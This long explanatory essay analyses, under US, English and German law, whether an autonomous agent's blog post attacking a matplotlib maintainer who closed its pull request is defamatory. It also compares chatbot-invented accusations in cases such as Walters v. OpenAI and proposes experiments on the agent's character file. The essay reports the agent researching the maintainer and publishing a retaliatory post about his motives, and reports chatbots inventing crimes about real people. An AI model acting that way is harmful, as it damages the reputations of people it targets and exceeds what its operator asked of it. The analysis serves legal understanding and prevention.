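OpenClaw has since reworded its default, and under the current *SOUL.md template* an agent should check before public actions "nobody asked for". That rule would stop some unwanted posts, but perhaps not this one, since the operator had asked MJ Rathbun to blog about its work.

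### What a rerun would have to vary

Replaying the rejection on a closed network could also test the character file. Researchers would keep the refusal, the blogging instruction and AGENTS.md the same, and compare at least five versions of SOUL.md:

- the default
- the default as rewritten by the Molty prompt
- the released file
- the released file without the opening, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech"
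- the released file with the default's boundaries put back

If the last version produced far fewer attacks than the released file, the released file's lack of boundaries would be more to blame than its combative lines. Each version would need testing on several models.

Researchers would need about 280 runs of each combination of file and model to distinguish an attack rate of 5% from one of 1% with the usual standards (80% power and a 5% significance level). Five files and three models make 15 combinations, or about 4,200 runs. That many runs is practical because the rejections would be simulated, but researchers would have to define what counts as an attack in advance.

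Drift needs a separate experiment, in which all the agents would start with the default file and work for several weeks. Some would have access to an archive of Moltbook, and some would have permission to edit their files. Researchers would save every version of each file and then put all the agents through the same rejection. Wilson and colleagues kept SOUL.md locked because of what had happened to Shambaugh, and they suggest that future work study agents that can edit it.

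## Defamation and the sentences it covers

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh called the agent's post about him a "defamatory rant", and The Decoder stated as fact that the agent had "defamed" him. No court has ruled on the post. A court would start with its wording, whatever led the agent to write it. Whether the post is defamatory depends on which sentences state facts, whether those statements are false, and whether they would make people think less of Shambaugh.

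### The elements in US law

Defamation is a false statement that injures someone's reputation. Lawyers call it libel when it is written and slander when it is spoken, though the rules for the two are now much alike. Each American state has its own defamation law, within limits set by the First Amendment. Volokh and Bambauer (2026), in *When Words Become Legal Weapons*, a podcast episode by two law professors, go through the elements. Slightly condensed, a plaintiff needs:

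- a false assertion of fact
- about a particular person
- communicated to at least one person other than the plaintiff, which lawyers call publication
- with the required fault, such as carelessness about whether it is true
- that tends to injure the person's reputation and causes damage, or is of a kind where courts presume damage.

The statement must also not be protected by a privilege, such as the one for testimony in court. A Rhode Island decision reproduced on Justia gives much the same list. It quotes the Restatement of Torts, a nonbinding summary of the law that judges often follow. The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatement, is revising the part on defamation and presented a first tentative draft to its members in 2026, according to The ALI Adviser's *Annual Meeting Spotlight on Defamation and Privacy*.

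Shambaugh would have no difficulty showing identification and publication, because the post had his full name in its title and anyone could read it. Identification is less simple in the other cases. TomWikiAssist referred to two Wikipedia editors by username, which identifies them only to readers who know who uses those names. If the false tip in Philadelphia didn't name anyone, no one could sue for defamation over it.

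It also wouldn't matter that a machine wrote the words. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that liability for defamation rests on culpability and publication and has never required the defendant to have written anything. Somebody still has to be the culpable publisher.

### Private people and public figures

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person must usually show at least negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care over the truth than a reasonable person would have. A public official or public figure must show "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require spite. On matters of public concern, private plaintiffs must also prove actual malice to recover punitive damages or damages that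 a court presumes without proof of loss.

The difference exists because public figures can usually get their reply heard and have chosen a life that attracts criticism. An Ohio newspaper column accused a school wrestling coach, Michael Milkovich, and a school superintendent, H. Don Scott, of lying under oath. Both sued. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), Ohio's highest court decided that Milkovich was a private person and Scott was a public official. Scott therefore had to prove much more than Milkovich about the same sentences.

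Shambaugh was probably a private person when the agent attacked him. A defendant could argue that he was a public figure within the narrow dispute over AI code, because he helped enforce a policy on such code for very widely used software. His later blog posts and interviews should do little to make him a public figure, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't create a defence by making their target one. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that targeted defamation had generally been reserved for public figures, and that "us common people" now get to experience it too.

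American plaintiffs also have to prove that the statement is false, at least when they sue a media organisation over a matter of public concern. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they lose. The Supreme Court left open in *Milkovich* whether this rule covers defendants outside the media, and it is unclear whether an anonymous operator whose agent has a blog could count as media.

### England and Germany

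English law is in most respects more favorable to the person attacked than US law is. A claimant doesn't have to prove negligence, and public figures don't face a separate rule, though a defendant can argue that publication was in the public interest. The defendant has to prove that the statement was substantially true. So if a court treated "he felt threatened" as a statement of fact, and nobody could prove it either way, Shambaugh would win on that point in England but lose on it in the United States.

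The Defamation Act 2013 made defamation harder to prove in England by requiring claimants to show that a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that this depends on the statement's actual effect, not only on how bad the words sound. Shambaugh would have some evidence of serious harm, since about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. A defendant would reply that most of those commenters did not, and that Shambaugh's own account reached a large audience.

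Germany, a civil-law country, covers much of defamation law in its criminal code. Section 186 covers factual claims that could degrade a person and that nobody has shown to be true, and section 187 covers claims the speaker knows to be false. Section 185 makes insult a crime, even when it is a pure value judgement or only the victim hears it. People can also bring civil claims for injury to their right of personality.

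German courts weigh the victim's honour against the speaker's freedom of expression before deciding whether to punish a rude opinion. They usually skip the weighing only when abuse has replaced any argument about the subject. The post about Shambaugh contained an argument about a real decision, so a German court would have to weigh a line like "insecurity, plain and simple", which an American court would probably dismiss as opinion.

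### A columnist, a coach and an opinion

The American distinction between fact and opinion in defamation law comes largely from the case of the coach, Milkovich. In 1974, a brawl at a match put several people in hospital, and the state's athletic association penalised the team. A court later overturned the penalty. The day after the ruling, the columnist, Ted Diadiun, wrote that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich and Scott had lied at the hearing. Diadiun had attended the match and the association's hearing, but not the court hearing.

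The Ohio courts eventually ruled that the column was opinion, partly because it carried the caption "TD Says" and ran on the sports page, where readers expect invective. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2. It refused to create a special exemption for opinion, reasoning that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar".

The Court relied on two existing limits instead of an exemption. First, a statement on a matter of public concern can lead to liability only if it can be proved false, at least where the defendant is a media organisation. The Court gave the example of saying that Mayor Jones "shows his abysmal ignorance" by accepting Marx and Lenin, which is safe because no evidence could refute it. Second, the statement must be one that readers could reasonably take as stating actual facts about someone. In an earlier case, a local paper had reported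 that people called a developer's bargaining position "blackmail", and the Court held that even a careless reader would recognise this as exaggeration and not as a report of a crime.

An opinion can still be grounds for a defamation claim if it implies facts that its author hasn't stated. The Restatement gives the example of a man who writes about his neighbour, "I think he must be an alcoholic." Readers may assume that he has seen evidence of this because he lives nearby. In a second version, the man adds that he has seen his neighbour only twice, sitting in the garden at about 5.30 with a drink and a radio. This version is not grounds for a claim, even though the inference is unreasonable, because readers have all the evidence and can reject the conclusion.

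The justices disagreed about how far this protection goes. The majority warned that giving reasons may not protect a writer whose facts are wrong or incomplete, or who has assessed them badly. Justice Brennan, dissenting, accepted nearly all of the majority's rules but thought readers could tell from words like "apparently" that Diadiun had run out of facts and begun to guess. The majority thought readers could take the column as a serious accusation of perjury, and that one could test the accusation by comparing what Milkovich had said at the two hearings.

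### Eight claims from the post

The table applies these rules to eight claims in the agent's first post, most of them in passages that Shambaugh reprinted on The Shamblog.

| Claim | Type | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because an AI submitted it | Fact | Yes, and it is essentially true |
| He did not close it because "the code was bad" | Fact | Yes, and it was true at the time |
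| Matplotlib merged his 25% speedup but not the agent's 36% one | Fact | Yes, from the pull requests |
| He hid comments from other bots | Fact | Yes, from the discussion on GitHub |
| He felt threatened and questioned his own value | Guess about his mind | Barely |
| He "lashed out" to protect "his little fiefdom" | Exaggeration | No |
| His motive was "insecurity, plain and simple" | Opinion | No |
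| He acted from prejudice | Opinion | No |

Two examples from Volokh and Bambauer fit the first and last rows. American courts generally treat "Betty is a racist" as opinion, because people mean different things by the word. "Betty fired this employee because the employee was black" is an assertion of fact, since it describes a specific act and the reason for it. The agent's accusation of "prejudice" is like the first example, and its claim that Shambaugh closed the request because an AI had sent it is like the second. But Shambaugh had given that reason himself, and a true statement can't be defamatory. Many readers also wouldn't think less of him for it, since other projects have similar rules.

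Besides the denial in the second row, the attack says that Shambaugh did not close the request "because it broke anything". *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post dated the day before the attack, suggests that an earlier version did break something. It describes cutting a matplotlib change from 52 replacements in 20 files to nine in four files, after which the automated tests passed. This was apparently the same request, though the agent later counted three files. Both denials are about Shambaugh's reason for closing the request, so neither the failed tests nor the maintainers' later doubts about the speedup make them false.

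The agent took speedup numbers from the record, which are facts, and concluded that Shambaugh was a hypocrite, which is an opinion. Its comparison leaves out that this issue was reserved for beginners, so a lawyer for Shambaugh could cite the majority's warning about incomplete facts. The defense could reply that the agent linked its article under the closed request, where his explanation was available, although people who found the blog another way would have missed it.

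The claim about hidden comments comes closest to ordinary libel in form, because it describes a specific act and someone could check whether it happened. But it isn't very damaging, since maintainers routinely hide off-topic and automated comments. Even if the claim were false, few people would think much worse of him.

"It threatened him" is the hardest sentence to classify. Courts regularly decide questions about states of mind, including actual malice, so a claim about what someone felt isn't automatically unprovable. The agent introduced the passage with "Here's what I think actually happened", but that doesn't settle the matter either, because the majority in *Milkovich* held that such a phrase doesn't by itself protect a statement. It matters more that readers can see the agent was guessing. The agent put an imagined thought in quotation marks, and its evidence was a closed request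 and a list of merged work. It didn't claim to know Shambaugh or to have heard from people who do. This is close to the second version of the neighbour example.

It was also a bad guess, since someone worried about being replaced probably wouldn't leave an easy speedup for a newcomer to make. But a bad inference from stated facts is normally still an opinion. Rathbun later dropped the "I think", writing in *Two Hours of War*, "This is ego and insecurity, not project protection". That version is a little riskier, but the same post gives the agent's grounds for the claim, so a court would probably treat it as opinion too.

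Four of the eight claims are therefore checkable. Two of those are true, the third is a selective comparison, and the fourth would do little harm even if it were false. The other four are the most hurtful, and they are also the ones American courts protect most strongly. A defamation suit in the United States looks weak based on these eight claims, though a court would read the whole post. The suit would look somewhat stronger in England, where the defendant would have to prove that the factual claims were true. The defendant could defend the insults as honest opinion if the post indicated the basis for that opinion and an honest person could have held it.

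### Whether the invented details matter

An invented detail of the kind Shambaugh complained about does not by itself make a statement libelous, because courts ask whether the substance of the statement, its "gist or sting", is false. In Volokh's example, someone who reports four robbery convictions when there were only three has made an error but not committed libel. The same would be true if the agent had miscounted Shambaugh's merged improvements.

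An invented detail matters more when it is damaging in itself. Suppose the agent had written that Shambaugh copied its code and merged it under his own name. That claim would be false, easy to check and very harmful to a maintainer, and it could support a lawsuit even if the rest of the post stayed the same. Language models readily produce plausible details like this, so a post can go from protected insult to actionable falsehood without any change in tone.

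A milder invention can matter indirectly, by removing the protection from an opinion that rests on it. The neighbour is safe only because he did see the man with a drink twice. If he made that up, his readers are judging from false evidence. The claim about hidden comments was one of the agent's few pieces of evidence for prejudice apart from the closure. If it was false, Shambaugh could argue that the charge of prejudice implied something untrue about how he treats contributors. The majority in *Milkovich* left room for this argument. Brennan would have allowed a suit over the false premise if the premise was itself defamatory, but over the conclusion only if it implied some further false fact.

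### Posts that are cruel but true

A post can do a great deal of harm even if nothing in it is false. Defamation law doesn't cover such a post, so the target would have to look to other areas of law.

False light is the legal claim most similar to defamation. It covers publicity that gives a false impression of someone, for example by placing a real photograph beside a story about other people. Diamond, writing in the Wake Forest Law Review about a lawsuit against Netflix, explains that a false light plaintiff must show that the publicity was "highly offensive" to a reasonable person, whereas a defamation plaintiff must show injury to reputation. Some states do not recognise false light. The claim might suit Shambaugh's complaint about missing context, but it fails against a post that is true and gives a fair impression.

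The Digital Media Law Project notes that true statements can't create liability for defamation but may create other liability if they are highly private. The usual test for this claim, called disclosure of private facts, is whether the disclosure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and whether the public has a legitimate interest in it. This would be the obvious claim to bring if an agent published a maintainer's medical history after the maintainer rejected its pull request. The attack on Shambaugh relied mostly on public records, so the claim would hardly apply.

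Harassment laws concern conduct, so truth is not a complete defence. Definitions vary between states, but they usually require a pattern of behaviour directed at a person. In England, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions. The agent published the attack, addressed Shambaugh by username in a comment, and wrote about him again the same day. One could call that a pattern, though a weak one, since the apology is dated the same day. These laws would much more easily cover an agent that posted about the same person every day for a month, even if every post were accurate.

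Extortion, which includes blackmail, requires a threat and a demand, so it doesn't fit MJ Rathbun's post either. The threatened revelation can be true or false, and a true secret may make a more effective threat. A cruel but true post could be a disclosure of private facts if it exposes something private, harassment if it belongs to a campaign, or part of extortion if somebody uses it as a threat. A single true post that draws on public records and comes with no demand will usually be none of these.

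### Is "hit piece" too strong?

If the post was mostly opinion, Shambaugh's other label for it, "hit piece", may also have been exaggerated. People write angry blog posts about maintainers without anyone calling them hit pieces. Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* described what agents like this one do as "writing pissy blogs", and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* called the post "an angry blog" in its headline. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6893* (2026) used a more careful phrase, "personalized accusatory blog post". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* doubted that anyone could know whether an autonomous agent had written a hit piece.

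This has some merit. The accusations are petty by the standards of political smears, and Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post and that watching young agents get angry was "almost endearing". But he was alarmed by what the same method could do to someone with secrets to expose, or to someone whose job application an AI system was reviewing.

"Hit piece" is a fair description of the agent's method, even though the post was probably not defamatory under American law. The label refers to how the agent went about it as well as how harsh the result was. An angry contributor typically complains about a decision, but this agent researched the person who had made the decision and built a story about his character. Rathbun called the result "scathing" and a "takedown", which is hard to square with the idea that the post was only a complaint about a closed request.

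## Chatbot inventions and targeted posts compared

As far as anyone has reported, no court has decided a defamation case about a post that an agent published by itself. The closest decided cases concern chatbot inventions, which are false statements about a person that a model makes up while answering a user's question. Individually, these statements are often worse than anything in the post about Shambaugh. They include accusations that real people committed embezzlement, murder or rape, and a court can check whether such claims are true. But some have had only one known reader, who didn't believe them.

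### How a model invents an accusation

A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text. When it lacks a fact, it often continues anyway, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to unclear limits on what a model knows, noisy training data and mistakes the model has memorised. The paper cites a study in which general-purpose models made things up in 58% to 88% of their answers to checkable questions about US federal court cases. Those models are now old, as is the model involved in the best-known lawsuit.

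In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not read it. Riehl kept asking, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary that described the lawsuit as being about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it identified as Mark Walters, a radio host.

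Nobody has traced what happened inside the model, but we can guess at the steps. The link gave it no text to summarise. A summary of a complaint has to say who did what wrong, and embezzlement is a common accusation in disputes over a non-profit's money. An embezzler needs access to that money, which suggests a treasurer, and the summary has to name one. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that Walters was a media spokesperson for the foundation, so the model had probably seen the two names together in training. He had never been its treasurer. Each step is plausible given the one before, and the result looks like a summary of a real document.

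A model can also link a person to the right event but give them the wrong role. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had exposed a bribery scandal, but ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for it. People convicted of bribery probably appear in far more articles about it than the people who report them.

Retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages to use in its answer, should fill some of these gaps. Popchanovska and colleagues describe it as a leading remedy for invention, but say it depends on the quality of the pages. Retrieval also makes another mistake possible, because a model that reads about two companies can attribute the conduct of one to the other.

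### Disputes without a final ruling

Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in 2023 and gave it 28 days to correct the claim. He had dropped the case by February 2024, mainly because of the cost, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes. By then OpenAI had changed what newer versions of ChatGPT wrote about Hood, and an older version returned an error message when users asked about him.

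Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate. Under that rule, Holmen did not have to show that anyone else had read the answer or that OpenAI had been careless, which are two of the main obstacles in a defamation suit. The rule protects only people, so a company with the same complaint would need a different legal basis.

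Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over the AI summaries that appear above search results. The company says a summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. In a letter sent with the complaint, it put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Google moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back to the state court on 9 January 2026 because Google had moved it too late. The federal court did not consider whether the summary was defamatory.

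Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Meta and Google. He sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot said he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and invented answers in its AI. They did not disclose how much, if anything, Meta paid. His suit against Google is still going. When 報新聞 checked on 15 November 2026, none of the disputes involving Hood, Wolf River, Starbuck and Walters had ended with a court ordering an AI company to pay damages.

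### Why Walters lost

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, ruling that the undisputed evidence left nothing for a trial to decide. The judge gave three independent reasons, concerning meaning, fault and damages.

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if readers could have "reasonably understood [it] as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The judge asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have thought. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about mistakes and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. The chatbot had told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a date before the lawsuit began. He also had a copy of the complaint, and within an hour and a half he had established that the accusation was false.

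**Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters called no one to contradict this. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, not negligence, because OpenAI would be liable for every error however careful it had been. Walters was also a public figure, who by his own count had 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment of his show. He therefore had to prove actual malice, and he could not.

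**Damages.** Walters admitted under questioning that the answer had done him no harm. Georgia courts can presume harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but his admission defeated the presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Goldman thought the case was too weak to offer much guidance, which seems right on fault and damages, since Walters supplied almost no evidence of either. But the ruling's reasoning about meaning could affect many more cases. Goldman pointed out that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits over chatbot inventions have no future. Walters had objected to this use of disclaimers before the ruling. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood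 gossip", who admits not knowing whether a story is true but tells it anyway.

This is a good objection to relying on disclaimers alone. In *Milkovich*, the Supreme Court refused to let writers escape liability by adding "in my opinion", and "this may be inaccurate" is not obviously different. The objection is weaker against the actual ruling, because Riehl had much more than a disclaimer to go on. ABA Journal reported that Walters's lawyer said after the decision that they were considering their options, but 報新聞 found no report of an appeal.

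### What the Delaware judge allowed

Starbuck's case against Google is stronger on the facts. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of the statements are true. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, before the first of the 22 statements, and he relies on these letters to show that Google was at fault.

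On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. A motion to dismiss comes before either side has gathered evidence, so the judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and ask whether the suit could succeed. In Delaware, a suit can proceed if success is possible, even if improbable.

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure he got from the AI itself. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot that he accused of constantly lying about him. Adams answered that the figure might be right and that the court could not reject it at this stage. The chatbot probably invented the figure too, since chatbots do not normally have access to a count of what they have told other people. Two people would be better witnesses, if Starbuck can find them. One is a woman who asked him about assault allegations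 she had got from Google's AI, and the other is a person who believed from the same source that he had been at the Capitol riot.

Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it because the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing the evidence, including which warnings Riehl had received. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any warnings, so the court would have to consider their effect later. Adams added that Delaware law does not require a plaintiff to show that a reader believed the statement, so part of the Georgia judge's reasoning about Riehl does not apply.

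Press coverage made the ruling sound broader than it was. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Google could be liable for answers from Bard, its earlier chatbot, that linked Starbuck to a white supremacist. But those answers date from 2023 and are not among the 22 statements he is suing over. Google also conceded, for this motion only, that something an AI writes can be defamatory, so the judge did not have to decide that.

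Surviving a motion to dismiss is only weak evidence of who will win. *Walters* survived one too, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes, and the Georgia court didn't explain why it let the case continue.

### The two kinds side by side

The table compares the answer about Walters with the post about Shambaugh.

| Point | ChatGPT on Walters | MJ Rathbun on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A journalist, who wanted a summary of a lawsuit | Probably nobody, though the operator had asked for regular blog posts |
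| Readers | One | Anyone who found the blog or followed the link from GitHub |
| Choice of subject | His name filled a gap in an answer about something else | He had closed the agent's pull request |
| Research on the person | None | His GitHub profile, his past work and a wider web search |
| Truth and falsehood | A false accusation involving real people and a real foundation | Mostly accurate records, with guesses about his motives |
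| Warnings | OpenAI's disclaimers and ChatGPT's own replies about its limits | Nothing comparable |
| Permanence | Another user might get a different answer | The same text for every reader until someone removes it |

How many people see an accusation depends partly on whether it is permanent. Suppose a chatbot invents a crime in 2% of its answers about someone, and 500 people ask about that person. About ten of them will see an accusation, perhaps in ten different versions. If 500 people open a blog post, they all see the same accusation and can quote it or link to it.

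The choice of subject matters most for prevention. OpenAI could deal with Hood's complaint by changing what its models wrote about him, because the error was in the model. Correcting what a model had learned about Shambaugh would not have prevented the attack, because the agent took its material from live web pages and wrote about him in response to something he had done that day. An invention, however, can harm someone who has never had any contact with an AI system, and Holmen could not have avoided his by treating chatbots differently.

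Research makes a post more persuasive. Riehl could disprove the embezzlement story by looking at the complaint, which contained nothing to support it. A reader who checks the post about Shambaugh finds that he did close the request and had his own speedups merged, and may then be more willing to believe that he acted out of insecurity. The difference is one of degree, though, because chatbot inventions can also seem credible. The answer about Holmen contained true family details that would have made the invented murders more believable to anyone who knew him slightly, and Starbuck alleges that Google's AI made up sources for its claims.

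Chatbot inventions and targeted posts raise different problems for a defamation claim. Chatbot inventions tend to be plainly false statements of fact, but it can be hard to show that anyone believed them. Shambaugh could easily show that people had read the post and agreed with it, but its most hurtful lines were opinions. An agent runs on the same kind of model as a chatbot, so it can also invent a crime and publish the accusation on a blog. That would be the easiest of these cases to win, provided the plaintiff could identify someone to sue.

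### The Walters grounds applied to a blog post

OpenAI's argument about meaning would be much weaker for a blog. Riehl had the warnings, the replies about the link and the complaint itself, while someone who finds a blog post through a search has only the post. Readers may not know that an AI wrote it. The post about Shambaugh made this clear, because its grievance was that he had rejected an AI's code, but another agent could easily leave it out. Knowing that an AI wrote an article is also different from being warned that it may have made up the facts. Some commenters sided with the agent even though they almost certainly knew it was an AI, since that was the subject of the dispute.

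An operator could state in a banner on the blog that an AI writes the posts and may get things wrong, which would help the defence a little. But readers can't tell from a general warning which sentence to doubt, and most won't have the relevant document open in another window as Riehl did.

The Georgia test could still protect much of the post about Shambaugh, since readers can see that the claims about his motives are guesses. If the agent had invented a crime, the operator could not make that argument and would have no chat warnings to cite.

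OpenAI won on fault with expert evidence that few operators could match. Goldman noted that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges it, and that smaller defendants may do worse. An expert is unlikely to testify that "you respond, dont ask me" shows industry-leading care. Shambaugh is probably a private person, so he would usually have to prove only negligence.

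He would still have to prove it, and *Walters* suggests that he would need evidence of what a reasonable operator does, not just an argument that the operator ran an agent knowing it could make mistakes. But the judge's worry about strict liability applies less here. OpenAI cannot have a person read every answer before the user sees it, so making it liable for all errors would threaten the whole service. Someone who runs one agent with one blog can read the posts before they go online, and requiring this would not stop anyone from running an agent.

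The ground concerning damages would mostly disappear, because it depended on Walters's own admission. A target who has lost a job offer, or who can produce readers who believed a false claim, has the evidence that Walters lacked. Shambaugh's position is weaker, because he has written that he could handle a blog post, and a defence lawyer would quote that much as OpenAI used Walters's testimony. The rule about corrections could also be a problem for a target in Georgia. Walters knew where to send a request, but for six days Shambaugh could have asked only an anonymous operator or the agent, which had already apologised without taking the post down.

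The result would probably be similar in England if a chatbot's invention had only one reader, who did not believe it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that the claimant would struggle to show serious harm. Tedone expects the harder cases to involve readers who rely more on what an AI tells them and wider circulation, and a targeted post has that circulation from the start.

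### AI summaries shown to every searcher

Google's AI summaries are somewhere between a private answer and a blog post. Each one responds to a user's search, though the user may have wanted only a list of links. It appears at the top of the page for many people who make the same search.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on such summaries on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about the summary Google showed for a search combining one of their names with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word to anyone who typed the name. The summary began with "Ja" (yes), described dubious business practices such as subscription traps, and advised readers what to do. It had confused the publishers with other firms. None of the linked pages made the connection, and the first source listed did not mention the publishers.

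The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google's AI had combined the pages into claims that none of them contained. It granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted. Under the German rule it applied, someone can get an order against a false statement without proving fault, so the court did not have to decide the question on which Walters lost. The publishers also did not have to prove a financial loss, since they wanted the statements stopped and were not seeking damages.

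Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, which was close to the argument that had worked in Georgia. The judges answered that being able to disprove a statement does not usually excuse the person who made it. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which has to be accurate for people who never open the paper. The summary was complete in itself and carried no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the summary would be of little use if everybody had to check every link.

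This is a more convincing account of how most people read than the reasoning in *Walters*, though the two courts were dealing with different readers. Riehl was a specialist who had the document. An ordinary searcher who asks whether a company runs a scam and sees "yes" has little reason to read further.

The case also shows that a summary can repeat the same falsehood even when its wording changes. The publishers recorded summaries on 20 January, 26 January and 10 February, the last after their lawyers had complained to Google. The wording varied, but the last summary's main points were similar to those of the earlier ones. A later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting the decision.

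A summary, like a chatbot invention, involves no grievance or deliberate choice of victim, but it reaches a large and mostly unwarned audience, as a blog post does. The Munich court found the audience and the wording sufficient and did not require the publishers to show that anyone had singled them out.

### Grok's public replies

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where it publicly answers questions that users ask it in threads. On 6 August 2025, it gave a German user a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. Grok wrote that one of them, the campaigning association Campact, received a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

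The reply began much like an ordinary chatbot invention. A user asked a question and Grok named Campact as one of five examples, so the user may not have asked about the association. Nothing suggests that Grok had a dispute with Campact or set out to investigate it. But anyone could read the reply at its own web address, and that is how Campact found out about the claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. If Grok had given the same answer in a private chat, Campact would probably never have known.

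The regional court in Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI on 23 September, 48 days after the reply (LG Hamburg, 2025). The judges acted without a hearing, partly because the reply was still online. Because the claim was damaging in its context, the burden of supporting it fell on xAI. xAI had been free to respond but submitted nothing to show that the claim was true, so the court treated it as untrue for the purposes of the case. That is weaker than a finding after a full trial. The order was also provisional, and its reasons take up about a page.

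The judges did not accept that people on X discount a statement because an AI wrote it, a point that is directly useful for judging an agent's post. They thought readers would give Grok's claims extra weight because Grok described its answers as based on facts. That description counted against xAI, whereas ChatGPT's replies about its own limits had helped OpenAI in Georgia. MJ Rathbun's post was closer to Grok's reply in this respect, since it presented benchmarks and merged pull requests as proof.

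The claim about Campact was also much milder than the one about Walters. Many respectable associations receive public money, and the court valued the dispute at only €10,000. Campact nevertheless won an order that carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, while Walters, whom ChatGPT had accused of a serious crime, got nothing. Much of that difference comes from German law and the remedy each wanted, but some of it arose because Campact could point to a statement that was still publicly visible.

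The Hamburg judges held xAI responsible as the operator of the account, reasoning that it had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them there. xAI had also built the model, and a court could locate the company. MJ Rathbun's account belonged to an anonymous individual who used models from several companies and published on GitHub's servers.

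## Who publishes an agent's post

xAI had both built the model and run the account, so the Hamburg court did not have to separate the two. In the matplotlib case, four parties had separate roles. An anonymous operator set up the blog, a company the operator has not named supplied the model, OpenClaw's contributors wrote the software around it, and GitHub hosted the page. Shambaugh could bring a defamation claim only against someone who published the post, and each of the four could argue that the others had published it. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* lists much the same candidates: a system's owner, its developer and whoever deployed it.

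MJ Rathbun itself can't be the defendant. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that the law classes AI systems as objects everywhere it has ruled on them, and that it normally traces harm done by an object back to a person. The word "agent" is misleading here because in law an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, and an employer often has to answer for what such a person does at work. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

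### What it takes to publish

Under the Restatement of Torts, publishing a defamatory statement means communicating it to someone other than its subject, either intentionally or by a negligent act. A person publishes an accusation intentionally by sending it to a newspaper, or negligently by leaving it in a shared office printer. Someone who mails it to the subject in a sealed envelope hasn't published it, even if a burglar later reads the letter. Negligence here means carelessness about whether other people would see the words. A plaintiff has to prove fault separately, which includes carelessness about whether the words are true.

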